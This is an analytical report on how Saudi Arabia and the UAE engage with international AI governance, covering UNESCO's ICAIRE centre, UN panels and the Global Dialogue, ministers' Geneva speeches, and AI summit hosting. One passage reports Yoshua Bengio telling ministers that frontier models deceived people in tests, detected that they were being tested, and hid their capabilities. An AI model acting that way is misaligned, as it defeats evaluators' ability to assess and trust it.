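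Slovenia's IRCAI is a fair comparison because it has the same status and works in the same field. It describes itself as a coordination point and "funding route" for projects that use AI to pursue the UN's development goals. It runs an academic journal, and in November 2025 European experts met in Ljubljana to discuss scientific cooperation in south-east Europe. IRCAI is based at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a large public research institute, whereas ICAIRE answers to the agency in charge of the government's AI policy. The Slovenian arrangement is better for academic credibility, while the Saudi one probably makes it easier to get a minister's attention and money for events. Neither centre has any say over how companies build frontier models, and their shared status does not give them any.

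IRCAI and ICAIRE cooperate more than they compete. In 2024 representatives of three category 2 centres discussed AI ethics and development at the GAIN Summit, according to AAP's *Announcement of ICAIRE's Classification as a UNESCO Category 2 Center*. In 2026 the two centres jointly organised the research workshop at UNESCO's forum in Riyadh.

### The text that ICAIRE promotes

ICAIRE's main purpose is to help countries carry out the UNESCO Recommendation. UNESCO's members requested it in November 2019 and adopted it in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. It covers, among other things, fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and security, and human oversight. Some of its provisions are quite firm. Member states agreed, for example, that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that as a rule people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

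UNESCO (2021) was also careful to reassure AI developers, noting in the Recommendation's preamble that dealing with risks and ethical concerns "should not hamper innovation and development". The Recommendation sets no capability level at which a developer must run extra tests, and no condition for releasing a model. A government could use its principles on safety and human oversight as a starting point for rules on frontier AI, but would have to work out all the details itself.

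UNESCO's practical tools fill some of the gaps. The best known is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which governments use to examine their own laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure for AI. UNESCO says member states have used it to identify the problems they face in carrying out the Recommendation. ICAIRE can help an Arab government complete the assessment and then train people in the skills it finds lacking. But UNESCO sets the questions, so ICAIRE would have to persuade UNESCO to add one about frontier models or study the subject separately.

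UNESCO relies on voluntary help to carry out the Recommendation, its flagship AI text, which gives a rich host an opportunity to influence the work. In October 2023 the Executive Board "strongly encouraged" member states to give money or other help to speed up that work, and invited them to pay for research and training and to supply experts, according to UNESCO's Arabic-language record. UNESCO will tend to do more of whatever states offer. Saudi Arabia has offered a centre, training and a venue. If it had offered a laboratory for testing models, UNESCO might have become more involved in testing.

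UNESCO has little influence over the main AI developers. The United States, where companies build most of the leading models, was not a member when the Recommendation passed. It rejoined in 2023, bringing the membership to 194, but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. American officials therefore have little reason to heed a UNESCO centre in Riyadh. American companies can still follow the Recommendation voluntarily. At UNESCO's forum in Slovenia in February 2024, eight companies, including Microsoft, signed an agreement to apply its principles.

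### The network with Kenya

In 2025 Saudi Arabia and Kenya proposed an international network for AI capacity-building. The New Delhi summit was meant to adopt the network's charter in February 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. The network counts as a proposal until someone confirms the charter and names the members.

Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and Saudi Arabia does not, so a joint project on testing models would have given the Saudis a link to that work. The two governments instead proposed a network for capacity-building, which is also what governments told the UN they wanted most. If the proposed network gets going, it would suit ICAIRE well, because ICAIRE already runs courses and could teach them to officials from many more countries. The network would have no more power over developers than ICAIRE has now.

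### What happened at the Riyadh forum?

UNESCO's ethics forum began in 2022, and the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Thailand hosted it before Saudi Arabia. The European Union has helped fund it since 2024, according to DevelopmentAid. The Saudi government had planned to hold the 2026 forum alongside the GAIN Summit in a "Global AI Week", during what it had named the Year of Artificial Intelligence. After SDAIA postponed the summit, the forum went ahead on its own.

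The centre opened on 15 September. At the ceremony, UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, said that AI was advancing at unprecedented speed "while governance struggles to keep pace", Xinhua reported. She wanted stronger global cooperation and a fairer share in AI governance for all countries. Alghamdi argued that countries should start from common principles but adapt their policies to their own priorities and cultures. That approach is reasonable for AI in schools or courts, where values differ. It suits catastrophic risk less well, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen in a country with relaxed rules endangers people in every other country too.

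Xinhua's Arabic-language report on the opening day put turnout at 1,200 but did not say how many of the advertised 194 countries attended. In one respect this is better evidence of convening power than the much larger totals for the GAIN Summit, because there was no trade fair next door and the people who came were presumably there to talk about AI ethics. It is less clear how many were foreigners, how senior they were, and whether any worked on frontier models.

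A proper comparison with the previous forum, held in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025, would need the same kind of attendance count for both. IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026) describes the Bangkok proceedings, a volume of 36 abstracts that IRCAI and UNESCO selected through a worldwide call for papers. UNESCO released the volume seven months after the event. If the Riyadh workshop keeps to the same timetable, its proceedings should appear in spring 2027 and give outsiders their first chance to see which subjects the researchers discussed.

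The announced themes were AI ethics and governance, capacity-building, responsible innovation and international policy, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. IRCAI wrote in its call for papers that the research workshop would take stock of the Recommendation after five years. None of this mentions frontier AI or people losing control of AI systems. Xinhua reported that delegates discussed how to align AI development with "safety and responsibility requirements". A panel may well have covered advanced models, but if the organisers had wanted the subject to be prominent, they would probably have put it in the publicity.

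Whether the participants agreed on anything is also unclear. The forum exists mainly to let countries share what they have learned, so it can be useful without a declaration. But the Slovenian edition shows that a host can get companies to sign commitments, even if only general ones. The day after the Riyadh forum closed, ICAIRE told Arab News that hosting it had affirmed the city's "advanced standing" in AI governance, according to the headline of Hassan (2026), *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*. Alghamdi made a similar claim at the 2024 forum, calling the launch of ICAIRE a significant achievement for the kingdom's AI leadership (Gad, 2024, *Al-Ghamdi*).

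### Does ethics work build the institutions that safety needs?

A defender of ICAIRE could reply that most governments have hardly anyone who understands AI. If a developer or a foreign safety institute warned such a government that a model could help criminals attack its power grid, the warning might sit in an inbox because no ministry was responsible for it. A readiness assessment at least makes the government decide which ministry is responsible. Training then gives that ministry a few people who can understand a technical report.

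Some of the work of regulating AI also carries over from one problem to another. Officials who check a hiring system for bias have to get documents from the company that sells it, run their own tests and decide what to do if the company refuses. They would need the same legal powers and much the same habits to check a model for dangerous capabilities. Nearly every government is also willing to meet about ethics, and people who have worked together on deepfakes will find it easier to call one another in an emergency.

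The argument is plausible, but testing a frontier model for catastrophic risk requires access to the model (preferably before release), a lot of computing power, and specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A course on AI ethics provides none of these. The British government created its AI Security Institute in 2023 because it was worried about the most advanced models, and it hired people for that purpose rather than building up from ethics training. Building general capacity also takes years, while the abilities of AI agents have been doubling in months.

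Ethics work could also take the place of work on AI risk. A minister who has hosted an ethics forum, signed a charter and opened a centre can tell the cabinet that the country is dealing with AI risk. Nobody has shown that this has happened in Saudi Arabia, but the mistake would be easy to make, especially because both fields use the same words (safety, responsibility, human oversight).

On balance, the defence is strongest for harms that a government can address at home, such as fraud, unsafe AI in hospitals, or a slow response to an AI-enabled cyberattack. It is much weaker for decisions about whether to train or release a dangerous model. A few American and Chinese companies make most of those decisions, and ICAIRE has no right to see their models or to stop a release.

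ICAIRE could do more without any change to its mandate, because its statute lets it carry out research, publish technical reports and make agreements with foreign organisations. Safety training sometimes works less well in other languages than in English, so a centre with Arabic-speaking researchers could test whether publicly available models give dangerous help in Arabic that they refuse in English, and publish the results. This would not require permission from UNESCO's General Conference or access to unreleased models. ICAIRE's listed programmes do not include anything like this.

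## How does the UAE work through the United Nations, and how does Saudi Arabia compare?

The UAE has mostly sought seats on UN bodies. It has served on the Security Council, its AI minister sat on the Secretary-General's advisory body, and an Emirati scientist now sits on the UN's panel on AI. This puts it slightly ahead of Saudi Arabia on seats. Saudi Arabia's most visible link with the UN on AI is a centre in Riyadh. The two countries look level in their influence over wording, because nobody has shown that either changed the wording of a UN text on AI.

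### The Security Council and the advisory body

The UAE was an elected member of the Security Council in 2022 and 2023. In the last weeks of its term, it and Albania organised an Arria-formula meeting on how AI spreads hate speech and false information, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Excellency Omran Sharaf Participates at At a UNSC Arria-formula meeting* (2023). Any Council member can call this kind of meeting, which is informal and cannot adopt a text.

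Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told the meeting that the UAE wanted a global framework that would let AI develop in its proper national or regional context and avoid opening up economic gaps between rich and poor countries. Nearly three years later in Riyadh, Alghamdi, the president of SDAIA, made much the same case for national differences.

This is a thin record for the UAE's two years on the Security Council. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023. But Saudi Arabia has no comparable record, because it turned down the Council seat it won in 2013.

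Both countries had a member on the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which SDAIA wrongly traces to its own first summit. The Emirati member was Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister, and the Saudi member was Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, who sits on the Shura Council, the kingdom's appointed consultative assembly. She went to Geneva with the Saudi delegation in July 2026, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The advisory body published its recommendations jointly, so outsiders can't tell which ones either member argued for or against.

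### How governments created the panel and the Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital technology, UN member states agreed to create the panel and dialogue that the advisory body had recommended, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. They still had to settle who would sit on the panel, who would run the dialogue and what each could discuss.

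That took several months of negotiation in New York, which Spain and Costa Rica led as co-facilitators. By 17 July 2025 the draft was in its fourth revision, which already left out military AI, according to the UN General Assembly text. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August without a vote.

Co-facilitators usually have more influence over a UN text than anyone else, because they prepare the drafts and decide which objections to accommodate. Neither Gulf state had that role, and neither led the Assembly's two earlier resolutions on civilian AI, both from 2024. The United States led the first, and China led the second, on capacity-building. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the American resolution, so co-sponsoring it shows little more than that a government had no serious objection.

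Governments had less influence over the choice of panel members than over the negotiations. Guterres picked 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and the General Assembly had to approve them. The Assembly approved them on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reported. The rules call for regional and gender balance, and members must disclose conflicts of interest, according to the Global Solutions Initiative.

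The Emirati member is Tuka Alhanai, an assistant professor of computer engineering at New York University Abu Dhabi. No Saudi is on the panel, according to the list of countries IISD published. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) calls her one of two "representatives" from the Arab region, though she serves in a personal capacity and answers to no government.

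Alhanai seems to have worked on the beneficial uses of AI for the panel's first report. When the panel presented its findings in July, Joëlle Barral thanked her as a colleague in the working group on science, health, education and agriculture. Another group covered security and the difficulty of making AI behave as intended. Alhanai may well have commented on that group's work too, since Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the panel, said that all 40 members had agreed on the report.

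### The two records side by side

Saudi Arabia spoke for the Arab Group at a June 2026 General Assembly discussion with the panel's co-chairs, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia urges responsible AI governance at UN* (2026). The UAE supported the statement and added points of its own. Speaking for the group is an advantage, but a modest one, because Arab states take turns doing it.

In its statement, the UAE asked whether the panel's report would cover people with disabilities, humanitarian work, and the energy and water that data centres use (UAE Mission to the UN, 2026). It listed "safety and responsible use" among its priorities for the coming Dialogue, but did not ask about dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

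These questions are a small test of the UAE's influence. The panel covered energy and water in its July presentation, but it had already chosen its themes by June, and Guterres was running his own campaign on AI's environmental impact, so the UAE can't take much credit. The seven working groups did not mention disability in their presentations.

Majed Sultan Al Mesmar, the head of the UAE's telecommunications regulator, also co-chaired an earlier AI Governance Dialogue with France's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, according to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue*. That was an International Telecommunication Union event, separate from the UN Global Dialogue despite the similar name.

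| Measure | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Member in 2022–2023, co-organised an informal meeting on AI | Turned down a seat in 2013 |
| UN advisory body on AI | Omar Sultan Al Olama | Latifa Al-Abdulkarim |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Tuka Alhanai | Nobody |
| Three General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI, 2024–2025 | Led none | Led none |
| Speaking for a group of states | No known case | For the Arab Group, June 2026 |
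| Running UN-linked meetings | Co-chaired an ITU dialogue | Hosted a consultation in 2024 and UNESCO's forum in 2026 |
| UN wording it is known to have changed | None | None |

The last row is uncertain because UN negotiations happen mostly behind closed doors, and either country may have won a phrase that nobody has reported. But Spain's digital minister reminded the hall in Geneva of his country's part in the 2025 resolution, and Gulf governments readily publicize their achievements. If Saudi Arabia or the UAE had played a similar part, it would probably have said so.

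Wealth seems to matter less at the United Nations than it does at a summit. The president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to co-chair the Dialogue, although El Salvador had no summit hall or sovereign wealth fund to offer in return.

### Smaller channels

Both states also hold events around the main UN meetings. In September 2026, during the General Assembly, the Emirates Foundation signed an agreement on using AI in philanthropy. *Emirates Foundation links up with Responsible AI to harness the tech* (Al Mahmoud, 2026) described the agreement as the latest step in a UAE-led push. A discussion of AI, philanthropy and inclusive growth followed at the UAE's mission in New York.

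A year earlier, the UAE had sent its foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, to the meeting that launched the UN Global Dialogue, according to Aletihad's *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance during landmark AI Global Dialogue* (2025). The UAE also told the General Assembly that it hoped AI's environmental impact would be discussed at the UN Water Conference, which it and Senegal were to host in Abu Dhabi in December 2026. That is a sensible use of its position as host, because cooling a data centre takes a lot of water and the Gulf has very little.

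Saudi Arabia's equivalent in Geneva was a session that SDAIA and ICAIRE ran with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that the kingdom helped found. The organisation launched a guidebook on ethical AI, according to RNA News' *DCO, SDAIA and ICAIRE Convene High-Level Session* (2026). Alghamdi also met the head of the International Labour Organization, a World Bank vice-president and Germany's digital minister, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Highlights Saudi Leadership in Responsible AI Governance During Geneva Meetings* reported. Such meetings can lead to projects, but neither government has linked any of them to the safety of frontier models.

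### What the two ministers said in Geneva

The UN Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Ministers had three minutes each before the organisers switched off the microphone, so they had to choose which parts of their policy to include. The account of the speeches below relies on the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a machine transcript of the opening day that is not an official record.

Guterres had just asked the ministers for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's other co-chair, had told them that no known technical method can guarantee that an AI system will follow human instructions, norms or laws. He added that frontier models had deceived people in tests, detected that they were being tested, and hidden their capabilities.

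Al Olama began with his country's record in ports, airlines and AI, and then made an argument about tyranny. People call a person merciful or tyrannical because of the decisions that person takes. AI agents now take decisions as well, so the same words may come to describe technology, and people have to shape it so that it turns out merciful. He said history had taught three ways to avoid tyranny, and gave an equivalent for AI of each:

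1. Separation of powers, which for AI means that "the many have access to this technology and not just the few".
2. Decentralisation, which he gave as the reason why the UAE invests in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America.
3. An independent judiciary, which he compared to institutions such as the UN acting as custodians of where AI leads.

He ended by asking delegates to be optimistic about the technology.

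The argument is more interesting than most of what ministers said that day because it starts from machines that make their own decisions. His first two remedies, however, address a different problem. Wide access stops a few people from keeping the benefits of AI to themselves, but it doesn't stop an AI system from making bad decisions. A farmer in Kenya and a banker in Dubai who use the same model are both exposed to its faults, and neither can correct them.

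The comparison with separation of powers is also loose, because constitutional separation of powers lets one institution block another, and a person who subscribes to a model can't block anything its developer does. Decentralisation has a similar weakness, since an Emirati company that locates computers in a data centre it owns in Africa may still control them.

The judiciary is the best of the three comparisons. Judges can demand evidence and give orders that people have to obey. The UN has no body with those powers over AI developers, and creating one would be a very large change. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* reported that Al Olama had called for independent judicial mechanisms across borders, but in the transcript he only draws the comparison and proposes no court, inspection or test. The National's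 summary of Combs (2026), in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*, describes Al Olama as giving priority to access and infrastructure. That fits the order of his list, although he never said the judiciary could wait.

Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister, said that two countries held 90% of the world's computing power and intellectual property for AI, and asked whether the UN accepted such a future for its more than 190 members. His claim about computing power matches the UN panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers. He presented Saudi Arabia as part of the answer, saying that it plans to reach 6 gigawatts of capacity over the next few years, while the world will need more than 80.

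Alswaha's main demand was that governments declare AI an "existential necessity", much as they had once treated the internet. He said they had declared the internet essential ten years earlier but then failed to provide it to everybody. The Saudi newspaper Okaz presented his demand as a call to make access to AI a human right. A year earlier he had warned of an "existential gap" in access, according to Arab News' *Saudi communications minister urges decisive action, global cooperation to address AI divide*. Alswaha uses "existential" for the danger of being left without AI, whereas people who work on catastrophic risk use it for threats to humanity's survival.

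In their speeches, both ministers objected to the concentration of AI in a few hands and presented their own country's investment as a remedy. Only Al Olama raised the question of what machines might decide. Neither minister asked for a test or limit for frontier systems or took up Guterres's proposal for common baselines.

A three-minute speech is long enough to mention it. Qatar's minister, Mohammed Al Mannai, had the same time and said that the dangers of insecure models do not stop at borders. Russell Dlamini, the prime minister of Eswatini, said that AI systems should not determine "their own growth path outside clear human authority". That is closer to the problem of losing control of AI than anything in the Saudi or Emirati speeches.

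### Governing models or governing their uses

The UAE's state news agency reported Al Olama's message rather differently. In its report, published as Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026), he called for a shift from regulation to governing AI's impact and outcomes, and from individual models to whole systems of governments, industries and society. He also promised that half of the UAE government's operations would include AI agents within two years. None of this is in the transcript of his plenary speech. He may have said it at another session, or the agency may have worked from a longer text. In Al Bayan's Arabic version of the report, he also said that countries would succeed through the trust they built in using AI, not only by owning the most advanced models.

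Al Olama had already raised this idea in October 2023. He told a conference in Dubai that nobody can govern AI as such, because a self-driving car needs very different rules from a language model, according to The National (2023). He wanted governments to regulate AI by its uses, sector by sector, and said that waiting 20 years would be too late.

This approach is sensible for most uses of AI. A hospital regulator understands medical software far better than a general AI agency would. It works much less well for catastrophic risk, because a general-purpose model can be dangerous before anyone has put it to a particular use. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, someone needs to discover that before its release, and no hospital or transport regulator is responsible for checking. If language models need their own rules, as in Al Olama's own example, a government could write rules for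 the most capable ones.

This may be the clearest difference between the UAE's position and the work of the AI safety institutes, whose staff test individual models. If the UAE brought its view to a summit, delegates could have a full and useful discussion of AI in schools, courts and hospitals without ever considering which models are too dangerous to release.

### When does wider access compete with limits?

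Both ministers expressed views shared by many developing countries. Uruguay's ambassador spoke in Geneva for the G77 and China, the main group of developing countries at the UN, to which both Gulf states belong. She called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for permanent, funded support for capacity-building.

Much of this helps with safety. Ressa told the ministers that most of their countries could not yet test or audit AI systems, and computing power and trained staff would change that. The panel's working group on security reported that model failures are especially hard to predict in developing countries, where researchers have less data. Zambia's ambassador, speaking for a group of countries that promotes capacity-building, asked governments to share risk assessment tools and safety test results.

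Guterres also said he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. A rich contributor could ask the fund to pay for testing as well. This would be a cheap way for Saudi Arabia or the UAE to support both access and safety, but neither minister suggested it in his speech.

The conflict starts when access means access to the most capable models. Ressa described a frontier model that had recently found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most secure operating systems. The same ability would help an attacker exploit the flaw. A developer with such a model has good reason to give it first to the software's maintainers and make everyone else wait. Governments would find that delay much harder to defend if they had declared access to AI a human right.

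The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists open models, which anyone can download and change, under the theme of bridging AI divides, and it lists safety as a separate theme. Open models are cheap, and a university in Riyadh or Nairobi can adapt them to its own language. But their developers can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. The benefits probably outweigh the risks for today's weaker models, but they would not for a model that could help to cause a pandemic. A meeting that discusses openness only as a matter of fairness is unlikely to establish which models are too dangerous to release openly.

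Computing power is a less direct problem, because a new data centre does not make any model more dangerous. But if governments agreed to limit the training of frontier models, they would have to track large data centres and perhaps restrict what companies do in them. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are building large data centres and want foreign customers for them, so both would have a commercial reason to oppose such a limit, even if their concern for poorer countries is sincere.

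## What can the host of an AI summit decide, and what does the UAE gain from its turn?

The host of an AI summit decides who is invited, which subjects get a working group and what goes into the first draft of the declaration. It can't make governments sign the declaration or companies keep their promises. The UAE should have these powers for the first time in 2028, and it will probably also have a say in who hosts next.

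### How a country becomes host

The best account of how this works is *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers from 2025 that Switzerland released under its freedom of information law. The papers come from the Swiss ministries responsible for communications (UVEK) and foreign affairs (EDA), which wanted the cabinet to back a summit in Geneva.

The ministries explained that the series has no formal process for choosing hosts. The previous, current and next hosts work together informally as a trio, and by late 2025 the current host customarily helped choose the next. India therefore had the decision on 2027, and the Swiss courted it for more than a year. They contacted the Indian organisers in December 2024, co-chaired one of India's working groups and planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum in Davos. They also budgeted 130,000 francs for the campaign,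 including 50,000 for a stand at the New Delhi summit. Other countries, which the ministries did not name, also wanted to host in 2027. Three weeks before the New Delhi summit, the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) still described the final decision as one for that meeting.

Nobody has published a similar account of how the UAE got the 2028 summit. By custom, Switzerland would have helped choose the next host in 2027, but President Parmelin named the UAE in February 2026, in the same speech in which he announced Geneva as the 2027 venue. One guess is that the UAE was among the rivals for 2027 and agreed to wait a year, but no official has confirmed this.

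The arrangement is also a little less firm than it sounds. In May 2026, Swiss officials told an online workshop that the UAE and Japan had both "expressed interest in hosting future summits", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). This was probably loose wording, since the Swiss president had already publicly named the UAE as a host, but taken literally it would leave 2028 open. A future host's turn depends only on the word of the other hosts.

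If the custom holds, the UAE will help choose the host for 2029, which may be the most underrated benefit of its turn. Japan belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and choosing a host that tests advanced models could do more for frontier safety than adding another paragraph to a declaration.

### What the host controls

The host first decides whom to invite, including whether to invite heads of government or only ministers. Entry to the main summit in Geneva will be by invitation only, according to the Swiss ministries UVEK and EDA. They recommended inviting ministers, mainly to save money on security, though they accepted that leaders attract more attention. They put the cost at about 5 million francs, compared with some 43 million for Bletchley and more than 10 million for Paris. The UAE can easily afford to host leaders, so it will have a choice that the Swiss felt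 they did not have.

Working groups have more influence on the content. They meet in the months before a summit, and ministers receive a draft text on each subject that has its own group. India had seven groups, including one on safe and trusted AI, and shared the chairs with other governments. Switzerland planned about five, which were to produce declarations or agreements before the summit.

These groups cost little, so a host can't blame the cost for leaving dangerous capabilities out of its preparations. The draft Swiss budget of December 2025 allots 85,000 francs to online meetings and one meeting in Geneva for all five groups, or about 17,000 francs per group. It allots 305,000 francs to branding and 375,000 to lunches and coffee.

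The host's diplomats draft the declaration and decide which changes to accept. The summit series has no voting rules and no veto, and a declaration represents only the governments that sign it. A large state therefore can't block the text by refusing to sign, though its refusal can make the text matter less. The host can either keep its wording and lose that state's signature or soften the wording until the state agrees.

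The United States and Britain both declined to sign the statement at France's AI summit in Paris in February 2025, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. No single redraft would have satisfied both. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration that promoted "voluntary, non-binding frameworks", in the words of Aletihad (2026). A host that wants every country to sign will generally have to accept terms like these.

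Sponsors can also gain some influence over a summit. The Swiss offered companies that paid at least 250,000 francs a seat on a panel in the official programme, six entries to the main summit and two places at a VIP dinner. In August 2026, the Swiss Federal Council promised in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that sponsorship "will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". Unless the Swiss have since changed the offer, the guaranteed panel seat gives sponsors a small influence on the official programme. The UAE would find it harder to separate sponsorship from the summit's politics, because its obvious sponsors, such as G42, have close links to the state.

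### Four hosts, four summits

| Summit | What the host emphasised | What it played down | Text | What outlasted the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier AI and its gravest risks | Bias, jobs, copyright | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | International AI Safety Report; Britain's safety institute |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, with innovation and inclusion added | Very little | Leaders' declaration and ministers' statement | Company safety commitments; network of safety institutes |
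| Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest, investment, French technology | Catastrophic risk | Statement without the US and Britain | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access to AI | Catastrophic risk | Declaration by 86 countries | Too early to tell |

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and kept it narrow. It deliberately gave little attention to harms AI was already causing, and campaigners complained about this. The summit's declaration recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific review of the risks, which became the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

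The Seoul summit was smaller and had fewer senior guests. South Korea hosted it jointly with Britain, which helps explain why safety stayed near the top of the agenda. Sixteen companies, including G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Several of the largest developers published their frameworks on time, but some of the other signatories did not.

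The summit that attracted the least attention produced the most specific promise in the series. Swiss officials noticed that Bletchley and Paris had received much more coverage, and a host that cares about its standing will notice this too.

The French renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit. According to UVEK and EDA, it addressed the use of AI in the public interest and promoted France as a centre of technology, while governments outbid one another with investment pledges worth hundreds of billions. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, opened it with President Macron and announced that India would host the next one. Diplo's *AI Summit in Geneva*, from an organisation that trains diplomats, also describes Paris as the summit where the focus shifted from risks to the economy and society.

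Middle East AI News reported more than 35,000 registrations for India's AI Impact Summit, with about 500 sessions, a showcase of over 500 start-ups, and 15 to 20 heads of government. India pushed hardest for access to computing power and data, and for AI that works in many languages. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop acknowledged that organisations from poorer countries took part on a larger scale than at earlier summits. The declaration had the backing of 86 countries, according to Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit* (2026). That is about three times as many as at Bletchley, though the Indian declaration requires less of them.

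Catastrophic risk was the reason for the Bletchley summit, shared the programme with other subjects in Seoul and was a side subject in Paris and New Delhi. Some of that shift would have happened under any hosts, because the alarm that followed ChatGPT faded and the Trump administration, which took office three weeks before the Paris summit, was openly impatient with talk of AI safety. But the French had chosen their title and themes in 2024, before the American election, so the new administration can't have been the main cause of the change in Paris. The comparison is decent evidence that a host can move a subject up or down the agenda. It gives less reason to think that a host can change what happens afterwards.

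The summit outcomes that lasted had their own resources or deadlines. The International AI Safety Report has a chair, a staff and a publication date, and it has continued under two hosts with other priorities. Britain's institute has a budget, and the company commitments had a deadline. A paragraph in a declaration, however well phrased, has none of these, and the next host can leave it out.

### Is the UAE co-chairing Geneva?

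The Swiss government has not said so. The claim comes from Emirati sources, and it has grown in the retelling.

On 19 February 2026, Parmelin told the New Delhi summit that Switzerland looked forward to working with the UAE, the incoming host for 2028, "as partner for the Geneva summit", according to ThePrint's *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit* (2026). *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Swiss public broadcaster's Swissinfo, also reports that he looked forward to working with the UAE, and does not mention a co-chair.

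Two days later, the UAE's state news agency announced that the country would "co-chair" the 2027 summit, in a report carried by Sharjah 24. Al Jundi (2026), an Emirati magazine, went further, describing the Geneva summit as "co-hosted" by the two countries. But Dubai Eye's *UAE to host AI Impact Summit in 2028* (2026) reported only that Parmelin had expressed interest in collaborating, and that Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, had welcomed this when they met.

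Swiss official announcements describe no formal role for the UAE. The Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) states that two Swiss ministries will organise the summit jointly, and it mentions the UAE only because Parmelin met the crown prince. According to the Federal Council's much fuller announcement in August, the communications ministry will lead, with help from the foreign and economics ministries, and Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, will coordinate the overall work. Neither that announcement nor the summit page that the Federal Office of Communications published two days later mentions the UAE.

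The UAE is probably a partner in Geneva because it hosts the next summit, and "co-chair" is probably its own name for that role. India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting in New Delhi, so Emirati officials may have assumed, or privately agreed, that they would get the same treatment. The Swiss could still confirm the title before June, but they use "partner" freely. In October 2026, Parmelin also called India a key partner for Geneva, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

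A co-chair would normally see drafts early and help settle the programme, while a partner may do little more than attend planning meetings. Switzerland has not published any task for the UAE, so there is no basis yet for crediting or blaming the UAE for the Geneva agenda.

The partnership is somewhat ironic, because in their 2025 papers UVEK and EDA warned the cabinet that other countries, "particularly from the Gulf region" (translated from the German), were trying to gain more influence over digital governance by attracting international organisations to their cities. The two departments argued for holding a summit in Geneva partly to defend the city's position against such rivals.

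### What is on the agenda in Geneva?

The June 2027 summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The main event should cost around 6 million francs, a little more than originally estimated. In September 2026, the communications minister, Albert Rösti, was confident that it would succeed despite its rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

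Frontier safety is not a named agenda item so far. The second of the two official priorities, "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", comes closest. Like Al Olama's proposal to regulate AI by its uses, it does not necessarily cover models that are dangerous in themselves. A session on safe use could include them, but it could also consist entirely of advice to users such as hospitals.

Swiss officials have been more specific about law. Parmelin told reporters in New Delhi that Geneva would focus on AI and international law, emphasising commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM. Four months later, ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026) reported that officials were still describing the summit in terms of international law and fundamental rights. The risks that the two ministries described to the cabinet in 2025 were discrimination,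 opaque decisions, misuse of personal data and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. These are serious risks, but not the catastrophic kind discussed at Bletchley.

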